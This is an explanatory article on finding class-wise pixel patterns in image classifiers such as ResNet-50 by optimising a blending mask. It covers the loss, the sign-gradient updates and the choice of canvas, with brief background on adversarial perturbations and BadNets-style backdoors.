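# Finding class-wise input patterns in image classifiers by optimising a mask

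## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole class

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "airplane", "frog" or "teapot". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of numbers that are set by training on labelled examples, not by rules a programmer wrote. Anyone with labelled test pictures can measure how often such a network is right, but it is much harder to find out what the network responds to in a picture. One way to find out is class-wise pattern search, which looks for a small set of pixels that makes a trained classifier predict one chosen class even when the pixels are placed on pictures of quite different things. The method comes from *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021), by Zhao, Ma and colleagues.

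### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017), the classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ that maps $N$ such numbers to $M$ probabilities, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, chiefly its weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

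$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A class can therefore gain probability because its own score rises or because the other classes' scores fall.

Training adjusts the weights until a number called the loss is small across the training images. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands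 of times.

After training, the same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. This input gradient has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. If the entry for some value is −0.2, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002. The estimate holds only for small changes, because the network is far from linear. Methods that alter an image by following the gradient therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

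### Two datasets and one network

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on two standard collections of labelled images. The smaller is CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers at three per pixel, so it shows little detail.

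ImageNet is far larger and more varied than CIFAR-10. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used the 2012 version, which has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The photographs come in many sizes, and researchers usually feed the network a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The classes include tench (a freshwater fish), academic gown and vending machine.

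Most of these experiments use ResNet-50, the 50-layer member of a family of networks designed by He and colleagues. They had found that adding layers to an ordinary network made it less accurate, even on its own training images. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. He and colleagues therefore added shortcut connections, with which a block of layers that receives an input $x$ outputs $F(x) + x$, so the layers only have to learn a correction $F(x)$ to the input. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. The ResNet-50 models that Zhao and colleagues studied averaged 94.2% accuracy over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 76.1% over 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

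ResNets are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the shape or texture it detects occurs. Early layers produce large grids and detect simple patterns such as edges. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 produce 7-by-7 grids from a 224-by-224 image and detect larger, more complicated patterns.

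### Heat maps for a single image

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations of a classifier, which concern one image, from global ones, which concern the entire model. It places "semi-local" explanations between the two. These cover a group of images with something in common, most often their class.

Saliency maps, the most familiar local explanations, give each pixel or region of one image a number for its influence on the score of one class. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to a given image it behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the input gradient of the class score. Their saliency map shows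 the size of that gradient at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) because pixel-level gradient maps, though finely detailed, looked nearly the same whichever class one asked about. It takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position but already responds to things like object parts. For a class $c$ with raw score $y^c$, each feature map $A^k$ gets a weight equal to the average gradient over its $Z$ grid positions:

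$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, $\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k$, with negative values set to zero. Suppose one filter responds to pointed ears and has weight 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to grass and has weight −0.2. A grid position with an ear response of 4 and a grass response of 1 scores 1.8. A position with no ear response and a grass response of 5 scores −1, which is set to 0. The map is then enlarged to the size of the photograph and shows a warm patch over the cat's head. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog.

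A heat map can look plausible and still mislead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. It also recounts two results that cast doubt on judging maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters or to the labels it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that several methods ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images, and found that some of the rankings were hardly better than random.

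A heat map explains the prediction for one image, so even a perfectly faithful one would not explain the class. If it highlights a dog's left ear, it does not show whether ears matter for dogs in general or whether that ear would matter against another background. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 50 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took an image that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, cut out the 10% that Grad-CAM rated highest, and pasted it onto test images of other classes. The pasted regions were poor at making the classifier predict the class they came from. The researchers admit that the comparison is a little unfair, because the Grad-CAM calculation does not require a region to work on other images.

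### Pictures of a whole class

One way to drop the dependence on a given photograph is to have the optimiser draw the picture itself. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. They started from a blank image and followed the input gradient uphill. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step for any unit of a network as $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial f/\partial x$, with $\eta$ the step size and $f$ the unit's response. Simonyan and colleagues deliberately maximised the raw score, not the softmax probability, since the probability can also climb when other classes' scores collapse. When they tried the probability anyway, the pictures were less striking. The results combine several aspects of a class's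 appearance in a single dreamlike image that matches no actual photograph.

When an image is synthesised, the optimiser can set every pixel to any value, so it often finds textures that activate the network strongly but mean little to a person. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found repetitive patterns and artefacts when they ran established methods on ResNet-50 and newer architectures. *VITAL* instead adjusts the image until the responses inside the network have the same statistical distribution as they do for real images of the class, rather than maximising the response. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues object to methods that rely on a separate image generator, because a viewer cannot tell how much of the picture comes from the generator and how much from the network under study. A milder version of this objection applies to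 *VITAL*'s own use of real photographs as a reference.

*Fill in the Blanks* (Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues, 2024) builds a picture of a class by averaging. The method takes one image, blanks out a random quarter of its pixels in 2 by 2 patches, and keeps the masked copy only if the classifier still labels it correctly. For each copy kept, it computes the small change to the pixels that would lower the loss. The average of these changes over more than 10,000 copies, reduced to its strongest parts, is meant to show the prototype of the class. A variant replaces the image a quarter at a time until no original pixels remain, and the classifier gave 93% of the resulting pictures the intended label. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same classifier supplied the gradients used to make the pictures. The average also retains a trace of the starting image, because all the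 masked copies come from it. The method has so far been tested only on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains similar images of clothing.

### Adversarial perturbations and backdoors

Work on class-wise patterns often uses terms from security research, which also studies small changes that alter a classifier's output. An adversarial perturbation is a slight change to an image, typically too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. An attacker can compute one from the input gradient of a network that nobody has tampered with. Most are made for a single image, but a universal adversarial perturbation is one faint change that works on most images.

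A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model performs normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training set. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks partly by when they happen in a model's life. This makes backdoors planted by poisoning easy to distinguish from perturbations, because poisoning corrupts a model during training, while a perturbation exploits a finished model.

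Gu and colleagues gave the standard demonstration with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained a network on the enlarged set. On ordinary digits, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the original images, so a buyer who checked only its accuracy would not have noticed the attack. On digits with the bright pixel, it gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. They repeated the attack on a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the detector classified about 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit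 sign with 95% confidence.

### The search for a class-wise pattern

The method of Zhao and colleagues borrows from both lines of work. It starts with a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and a target class, which the search tries to make the classifier predict. One fixed image, the canvas, supplies the pixels of the pattern; it may be a photograph of the target class, a photograph of something else, or a plain white square. The clean images are unaltered pictures from classes other than the target. A mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 with one number per pixel, sets how much of the canvas replaces the clean image at each point. Gradient steps adjust the mask to raise the probability of the target class, while a penalty keeps the mask small, and the few canvas pixels that remain form the class-wise pattern. (Trigger inversion, the attempt to reconstruct a planted trigger from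 a suspect model, uses much the same mathematics.) Zhao and colleagues argue that the pattern explains more than the single picture it is cut from, because the search depends on how the network has learned the entire class, and because a white canvas resembles no member of any class. Their argument has force, but the generality they test is that the pattern works on many different clean images, and the search need not use any further pictures of the target class. The method therefore answers a narrow question, namely which few pixels of this canvas, pasted in the same positions onto images of other classes, make this classifier predict the target class.

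## The canvas and the blended image

During the search, the classifier never receives the canvas by itself. It receives a blended image, which Zhao and colleagues compute with the formula

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1 - m) * x_n$$

Here $x_c$ is the canvas, $x_n$ is a clean image, $m$ is the mask, and the asterisk means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result, $\tilde{x}$, goes into the classifier like any other image.

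### Reading the formula pixel by pixel

Suppose one pixel of the canvas is orange, with red 0.9, green 0.6 and blue 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel at the same position in the clean image is blue, with red 0.1, green 0.4 and blue 0.8. If the mask is 0 there, the canvas contributes nothing and the pixel stays blue. If the mask is 1, the clean image contributes nothing and the pixel turns orange. At 0.5, each image contributes half, so all three values become 0.5 and the pixel turns mid-grey. Zhao and colleagues start with a mask of 0.5 everywhere, so the first blended images look like double exposures. Where the canvas and the clean image have the same colour, the mask value makes no difference.

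The formula applies the same canvas and mask to every clean image; only $x_n$ changes. The canvas's colours and pixel positions are fixed. A pixel from the top left corner of the canvas can only appear in the top left corner of the clean image, because the formula cannot shift, turn or resize anything.

The mask also has just one value per pixel, which applies to red, green and blue alike. If each colour had its own value, the search could produce colours that the canvas does not contain. For example, a white canvas pixel over a black clean pixel could become pure red, through a mask of 1 for red and 0 for green and blue. With a single value, that pixel can only become a shade of grey.

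With the colours fixed, the search only has to choose which canvas pixels to keep. The mask has 1,024 values for a CIFAR-10 image and 50,176 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. A pattern that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image has about 51 pixels, and there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose them. Fixing the colours narrows the search considerably, but it does not guarantee that the resulting pattern will look like anything recognisable.

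Researchers still use masks of this kind to explain predictions for single images. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps a model's output close to its output for the whole photograph. Their composite keeps the original pixels where the mask is high and fills the rest with a mixture of two copies of the same photograph, one heavily distorted and one blurred. In the class-wise search, by contrast, the part outside the pattern is an intact picture of something else, with plenty of evidence for its own class. The pattern has to outweigh that evidence on many pictures at once.

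### Choosing a canvas

Zhao and colleagues used four kinds of canvas. The first is a photograph of the target class that the classifier recognises with high confidence, so it contains pixels that the classifier already links to the class. The second is an image that the classifier confidently mistakes for the target, such as a picture of a truck that it labels "automobile". It contains whatever features caused the error, but no real member of the class. The third is a random image, which is not chosen for any link to the class. The fourth is a plain white canvas. Every pattern cut from it consists of white pixels, so patterns for different classes can differ only in how those pixels are arranged.

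The colours of these canvases are deliberately not optimised. A search that could change the colours as well as the mask could add an adversarial perturbation to the canvas. The pattern's effect might then come from finely tuned noise, and a person would learn little by looking at it.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, had taken the same precaution. They wanted to show how a photograph of one bird species would have to change for a classifier to call it another species. They thought that optimising the pixels directly was unlikely to give interpretable results, so they copied regions from a real photograph that the classifier already assigned to the other species. They called this second photograph the distractor. Their formula has nearly the same form as the one above:

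$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the grids of features that the network computes from the original photograph and the distractor. The vector $a$ marks the grid cells to replace, $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell, and $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells. The distractor's beak can therefore move to where the original bird has its beak, whereas a canvas pixel has to stay in place. The edit also needs to work on only one photograph.

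Goyal and colleagues limited the number of replaced cells because replacing all of them would turn one photograph into the other. The class-wise search has the same problem. If the canvas is an airplane that the classifier recognises confidently, a mask of 1 everywhere turns every blended image into that airplane, so the mask always succeeds but explains nothing. A white canvas avoids this unless the classifier labels a blank image as the target class.

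In principle $a$ should contain only zeros and ones, as a finished pattern should, but fractional values make it possible to use gradients. Goyal and colleagues found that in about 80% of cases on bird photographs, the version with fractional values reached the same answer as trying every replacement.

Borrowing from real images is still common. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) gives the practical reason that suitable distractors are easy to find in existing datasets.

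A single photograph may be a poor source because the object is partly hidden or sits where its pixels are of little use on other pictures. Zhao and colleagues therefore try about five canvases for each class, run the search on each, and keep the pattern with the lowest loss, the quantity that the search minimises. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, saw a similar benefit in problems like identifying bird species. With several distractor images, their explanations distinguished the classes better and replaced fewer regions.

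### Does the pattern belong to the class or to the canvas?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the pattern is class-wise even though all its pixels come from one picture. The classifier was trained on all the images of the class, so its response to a pasted pixel depends on what it learned from all of them. The search selects canvas pixels by that response across many clean images, so a detail that works only in its original surroundings on the canvas should drop out. The canvas only supplies the candidate pixels; if it did more, a white canvas should fail. They conclude that the pattern shows something about the class as the network has learned it.

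The premise about training is true, but it is weak support for calling the pattern class-wise. Everything a network computes depends on all of its training, including a heat map for one photograph, and nobody calls such a heat map class-wise. The premise about many clean images is much stronger, and an experiment can check it. However, it only supports the claim that the pattern works whatever the background, not that most airplanes contain the pattern.

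The canvas supplies the candidate patterns, so it also limits what the search can find. If the canvas shows an airplane from the side, low in the frame, the search can only find patterns from that view and in that position. The network may respond just as strongly to a pair of wings seen from below, but the search cannot find them on that canvas.

A white canvas avoids this problem because it offers every possible arrangement of white pixels. It may not be an ideal test, though, since experiments on blanking out parts of images suggest that white pixels may themselves affect a classifier's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) painted black squares of 16 by 16 pixels over ImageNet photographs. As they added more squares, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter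 of the picture covered, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Researchers have used black, random colours, noise and blur to represent missing parts of an image, but Jain and colleagues found no clear justification for any of these choices.

The outline of a covered area also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that covering scattered squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than covering the most important regions first. They attribute this to the maze-like pattern that scattered squares form, whereas the important regions tend to lie together. They then changed the network so that each layer processed only the uncovered part of the image. With half of the picture removed at random, accuracy stayed above 70%. The visible pixels were evidently enough to classify most photographs,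 so much of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the filler.

Both experiments show that a ResNet-50 responds to flat patches and to the shapes they form. However, they covered far more of the image than a class-wise pattern does, and they used black or grey, so we cannot use them to predict the effect of a few white pixels. Their finding helps Zhao and colleagues' argument in one respect. The canvas contains no object, so when a white pattern works, its effect must come from the way the network responds to that arrangement of white. But the arrangement need not resemble the target object. If the target class were "crossword puzzle", a scatter of flat squares might do well just because flat squares already push the network towards that class.

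Comparing patterns from different canvases is a more direct test, and it gives different results on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the patterns for a class look alike whichever kind of canvas they come from, as expected if the network had a single favoured pattern for the class and the search could find it from any canvas. On ImageNet, the patterns differ from canvas to canvas. This may be partly because CIFAR-10 pictures are small, which leaves little room for alternative patterns. Objects in ImageNet pictures also vary more in position, scale and viewpoint. The ImageNet result rules out the strongest reading of "class-wise", that each class has one pattern which any reasonable canvas will reveal. The patterns can still be class-wise in a weaker sense, since a pattern can work across many clean images even if another canvas would have produced a different one.

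### How much the canvas matters

Zhao and colleagues also report the predictive power of the patterns from the top five canvases when each pattern covers 5% of the image. To calculate it, they paste the pattern onto clean images, measure how often the classifier assigns those images to the target class, and divide that rate by the classifier's accuracy on real images of the class.

| Target class | Dataset | Weakest of five canvases | Strongest of five canvases | Strongest divided by weakest |
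|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | CIFAR-10 | 0.392 | 0.745 | 1.9 |
| Bird | CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.665 | 3.0 |
| Frog | CIFAR-10 | 0.135 | 0.383 | 2.8 |
| Hook | ImageNet | 0.511 | 1.271 | 2.5 |

If the classifier is as accurate on airplanes as it is on average over the ten classes (94.2%), the weakest airplane canvas makes it label about 37% of the clean images "airplane", and the strongest about 70%. With the strongest "hook" canvas, the classifier labels the pasted pictures "hook" more often than it does real photographs of hooks, so the ratio of the two rates is above 1.

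These differences are large for a choice that is only supposed to supply candidates. They also show that CIFAR-10 patterns can look broadly alike without being equally strong. With only about 51 pixels involved, small differences in colour and position can evidently matter a lot.

The spread makes it risky to compare classes using one canvas each. Airplane's best result is almost twice frog's, which suggests that the network is easier to push towards "airplane". But airplane's weakest result, 0.392, is barely above frog's best, 0.383, and well below bird's best, so someone who tried only one canvas per class could easily rank bird above airplane.

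The main 5% figures that Zhao and colleagues give for each class match the best of the five canvases. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a strong small pattern exists, but these figures do not describe a typical canvas. They are best read as lower limits on what is possible, because a sixth canvas might have done better. A weak result is even harder to interpret. If the researchers had tried only the canvas that scored 0.135, they might have concluded that this network has no strong small pattern for frogs, although another canvas gave one almost three times as strong.

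### One pattern for a class that has several

Independent evidence suggests that classifiers have several ways of recognising the same thing, even within one photograph. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) looked for minimal sets of image patches sufficient for a confident classification. On average, an image had about two such sets with no patch in common, and about five if any two sets could share one patch.

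The variety grows for a whole class. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) collected minimal sets of regions for many images of a class. Each set had to preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original score when everything else was blurred. They then translated the regions into named parts, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, and built a list of rules by repeatedly adding the combination that covered the most remaining images. For the bee-eater, a colourful bird in ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed several rules, each covering only some of the test images. The part names are approximate, since the automatic labelling averaged 84% accuracy over 158 ImageNet classes, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why several rules were needed.

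A single class-wise pattern is like one entry in such a list. It shows that one arrangement of pixels is enough for the classifier to predict the class at the measured rate. It doesn't show that the arrangement is necessary, or that the classifier relies on anything similar when it labels ordinary photographs of the class. Running the search on more canvases can add entries, but it can't show that the list is complete.

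An entry also does not necessarily carry over to another network. When Trędowicz and colleagues compared architectures on the same images, the models often relied on different regions even though the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. A pattern found with a ResNet-50 is therefore evidence of how that ResNet-50 has learned "airplane", and a classifier with a different architecture may respond to other pixels even if it is equally accurate.

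## The loss and the gradient steps that shape the mask

The search judges a mask by a single number, the loss, and changes the mask to make that number smaller. For one clean image, Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$L = -\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\lVert m \rVert_1$$

In the first part, $y$ is the target class and $f_y(\tilde{x})$ is the probability the classifier gives it for the blended image. The second part is the L1 penalty. $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's absolute values, which is the same as the sum of its values because none are negative. Dividing by $n$, the number of pixels, turns the sum into an average, so $\alpha$ is the penalty for a mask that is 1 everywhere. The researchers set $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the examples below use 0.2.

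The first part of the loss is cross-entropy with the target class in place of the true label. The penalty cannot exceed 0.2, so it has little effect until the classifier already gives the target class a high probability.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) described a similar loss for single photographs. Its "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of an image that keeps the classifier's score for a class high. It also uses a mask between 0 and 1 with an L1 penalty, but it maximises the score itself, in practice the softmax probability, rather than its logarithm. With the logarithm, raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 2.3, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by less than 0.1, even though the two gains are equally large in plain probability. The search therefore concentrates on the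 clean images whose target probability stays lowest when the pattern is applied.

Because the loss uses a softmax probability, a pattern can succeed either by raising the target class's score or by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose the classifier gives a clean picture of a ship a probability of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.05 for "airplane", the target. Raising the airplane score by 0.1 raises the logarithm of the target's probability by about 0.095, and lowering the ship score by 0.1 raises it by about 0.09. So pixels that merely disrupt the evidence for a ship could end up in the pattern. The variety of clean images limits this, since a pixel that only works against ships does nothing for pictures of frogs and trucks.

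### The gradient for one mask value

To improve the mask, the search needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each mask value. Take pixel $i$ and colour $j$ (red, green or blue). The blended brightness there is $\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_i x_{c,ij} + (1 - m_i) x_{n,ij}$. If $m_i$ rises by 0.01, this brightness changes by 0.01 times the difference between canvas and clean image, and no other pixel of the blended image changes. The chain rule multiplies that difference by the classifier's sensitivity to the brightness and adds up the three colours:

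$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = -\sum_{j} \frac{\partial \log f_y(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_{ij}}\,(x_{c,ij} - x_{n,ij}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

Backpropagation supplies the first factor in the sum for all pixels at once. The last term is the same for every pixel, because raising any mask value by a given amount adds the same penalty. This term is 0.2/1,024, or about 0.0002, for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.000004 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. A mask value should rise when the classifier's part of the gradient outweighs this term and otherwise fall.

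The orange canvas pixel in the earlier example differs from the blue clean pixel by 0.8 in red, 0.2 in green and −0.6 in blue. Suppose the sensitivities of the log-probability to these colours are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.03. The products are 0.040, −0.004 and −0.018, which add up to 0.018, so the gradient is −0.018 + 0.0002 and the mask value should rise. The blue product is negative because more blue here would raise the target's log-probability, and moving towards orange removes blue. If the sensitivity to blue were 0.06, the three products would add up to zero. The classifier's part of the gradient would then be zero, even though the classifier is sensitive to all three colours and the two images look very different at this pixel. This is a drawback of having one mask value per pixel.

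The signal also vanishes wherever the canvas and the clean image have the same colour, because their difference is zero. For example, if the canvas is white, a clean image with a white background gives no information about its background pixels, however much the classifier relies on them. Only the penalty affects the mask there, and it pushes the mask values down.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes the same blind spot in integrated gradients. That method adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, called the baseline, to the photograph, and multiplies them by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore get no credit for the prediction. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the problem. The class-wise search does something similar, because hundreds of clean images will rarely all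 match the canvas at the same position. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which explains single images, fills the masked-out area with a new random colour at every step so that important black pixels also show up.

### What the penalty buys

If the canvas is a photograph that the classifier confidently labels "airplane", a mask of 1 everywhere brings the first part of the loss close to 0, and without a penalty no mask could do noticeably better. The penalty adds 0.2 to the loss for this mask, but only 0.01 for a mask that is 1 on 5% of the pixels and 0 on the rest, a difference of 0.19. Since $-\log 0.83$ is about 0.19, the small pattern has the lower loss as long as the target's probability stays above about 0.83. This threshold rises to 0.91 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and falls to 0.75 if $\alpha$ is 0.3.

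The loss averages the logarithms over many clean images, so a few failures can raise it sharply. A pattern that gives the target a probability of 0.99 on nine images and 0.05 on the tenth has an average classification loss of 0.31, which is more than the 0.19 it saves.

By this arithmetic, some of the 5% patterns that Zhao and colleagues report are too small to minimise the loss. Their best frog pattern had a predictive power of 0.383. If the classifier is about as accurate on frogs as on other classes, the pattern made it predict "frog" for about 36% of the clean images. On the other 64%, "frog" had a probability of at most 0.5, so each of those images added at least 0.69 to the total. The average loss is then at least 0.44, more than twice the loss from pasting in an entire photograph that the classifier confidently recognises as a frog. The penalty favours smaller masks, but at these settings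 it cannot be what reduces the pattern to 5%, which takes a separate cut-off after the search.

A larger $\alpha$ would favour smaller masks, but its value has to be chosen by hand because the classifier does not determine it. At 0.2, covering another 1% of the image adds as much to the loss as letting the target's probability fall by 0.2% of its value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) makes this objection to the loss that Fong and Vedaldi used, arguing that the meaning of the trade-off is unclear because the model's response, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit. One alternative is to fix the limits in advance. *SSplain* (2025), a method that explains how a network classifies retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease of premature babies), treats sparsity and the range from 0 to 1 as constraints that the mask must satisfy,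 and leaves only smoothness as a penalty.

The penalty is the sum of the mask values, although the size of a pattern is a count of its pixels. Gradient steps can't minimise that count directly, because lowering a mask value from 0.40 to 0.39 does not change how many values are above zero. A sum of squares would also work poorly, because the gradient for each value would shrink along with the value and leave many faint pixels. The gradient of the plain sum is the same at 0.9 and at 0.01, so it can take a value all the way to zero. Researchers who search for backdoor triggers face the same choice. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the method Neural Cleanse minimises the L1 norm of its mask while also optimising the colours, and DualTanh approximates the pixel count with smooth functions.

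### The update algorithm

The search itself is short:

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Take a batch of four clean images and blend each of them with the canvas, using the same mask.
3. Run the blended images through the classifier, add up their losses and compute the gradient for every mask value.
4. Lower a mask value by 0.02 if its gradient is positive and raise it by 0.02 if its gradient is negative.
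5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, then go on to the next batch.

The search stops after five passes through the clean images. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues use a fifth of the test set, leaving out the target class. That gives about 1,800 clean images, or 450 batches of four, so the mask receives about 2,250 updates over the five passes. A mask value can move from 0.5 to either end of its range in 25 updates. The outline of the pattern could therefore, in principle, appear after the first 100 clean images, when the blended images are still double exposures unlike anything in the training set. The remaining updates leave plenty of time for corrections.

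In their main text, Zhao and colleagues say that they use standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps proportional to the gradient on a small batch, but their written-out algorithm uses only the sign of the gradient. If a CIFAR-10 pixel makes no difference to the classifier, its gradient is just the penalty's 0.0002. With ordinary SGD and a step size of 0.02, its mask value would fall by about 0.000004 per update and would still be about 0.49 at the end of the search. Even if adding up four images quadruples the penalty's gradient, the value would end at about 0.46. With sign steps, it reaches 0 after 25 updates. Using the sign makes the mask values of irrelevant pixels shrink as fast as those of harmful ones, which allows such a weak penalty to clear most of the mask. Implementing the method as the text describes it could therefore leave much of the mask grey.

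Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, explain the difference between the two rules geometrically. Both move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given length, but they measure length differently. Ordinary gradient descent uses straight-line distance, so coordinates with larger gradients move further. Sign descent limits only the largest change to any single coordinate, so moving every coordinate by the full amount lowers the loss most.

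Sign steps of this kind are common. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a study of adversarial perturbations, traces them in that field to the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It describes them as still the preferred choice when an attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, although they discard the size of the gradient. Adam, the popular optimiser Fong and Vedaldi used to compute their masks, is closer to sign descent than its formula suggests. It rescales each coordinate's step according to how much the gradient there varies. When Balles and colleagues shuffled these scaling factors among the coordinates, or replaced them with their average, small image classifiers trained about as well as before.

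### A worked example with four pixels

A reader can follow the whole search by hand on an image of four greyscale pixels. A logistic classifier multiplies the four brightness values by the weights 3, 1, −2 and 0, adds the products and subtracts 1 to get a score $z$, then converts $z$ into a target probability of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The canvas is white (all 1) and the clean image is black (all 0), so the blended image has the same values as the mask. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the penalty contributes 0.2/4, or 0.05, to each gradient.

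At the start every mask value is 0.5. The score is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the target probability is 0.5. For this classifier, the gradient for pixel $i$ with weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = -(1 - f_y)\,w_i + 0.05$$

which gives −1.45, −0.45, 1.05 and 0.05 for the four pixels. The first two mask values rise by 0.02 and the other two fall by 0.02, so the mask becomes (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48). The fourth pixel has no effect on the classifier, but its mask value falls exactly as much as that of the third, which works against the target.

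The signs stay the same for the next 24 updates:

| Updates | Mask | Target probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.500 | 0.793 |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48) | 0.530 | 0.735 |
| 10 | (0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.769 | 0.363 |
| 25 | (1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.953 | 0.149 |
| 28 | (1.00, 0.94, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.950 | 0.149 |

The penalty is 0.1 in the first four rows because the two rising values balance the two falling ones, so all of the improvement over those rows comes from the classifier.

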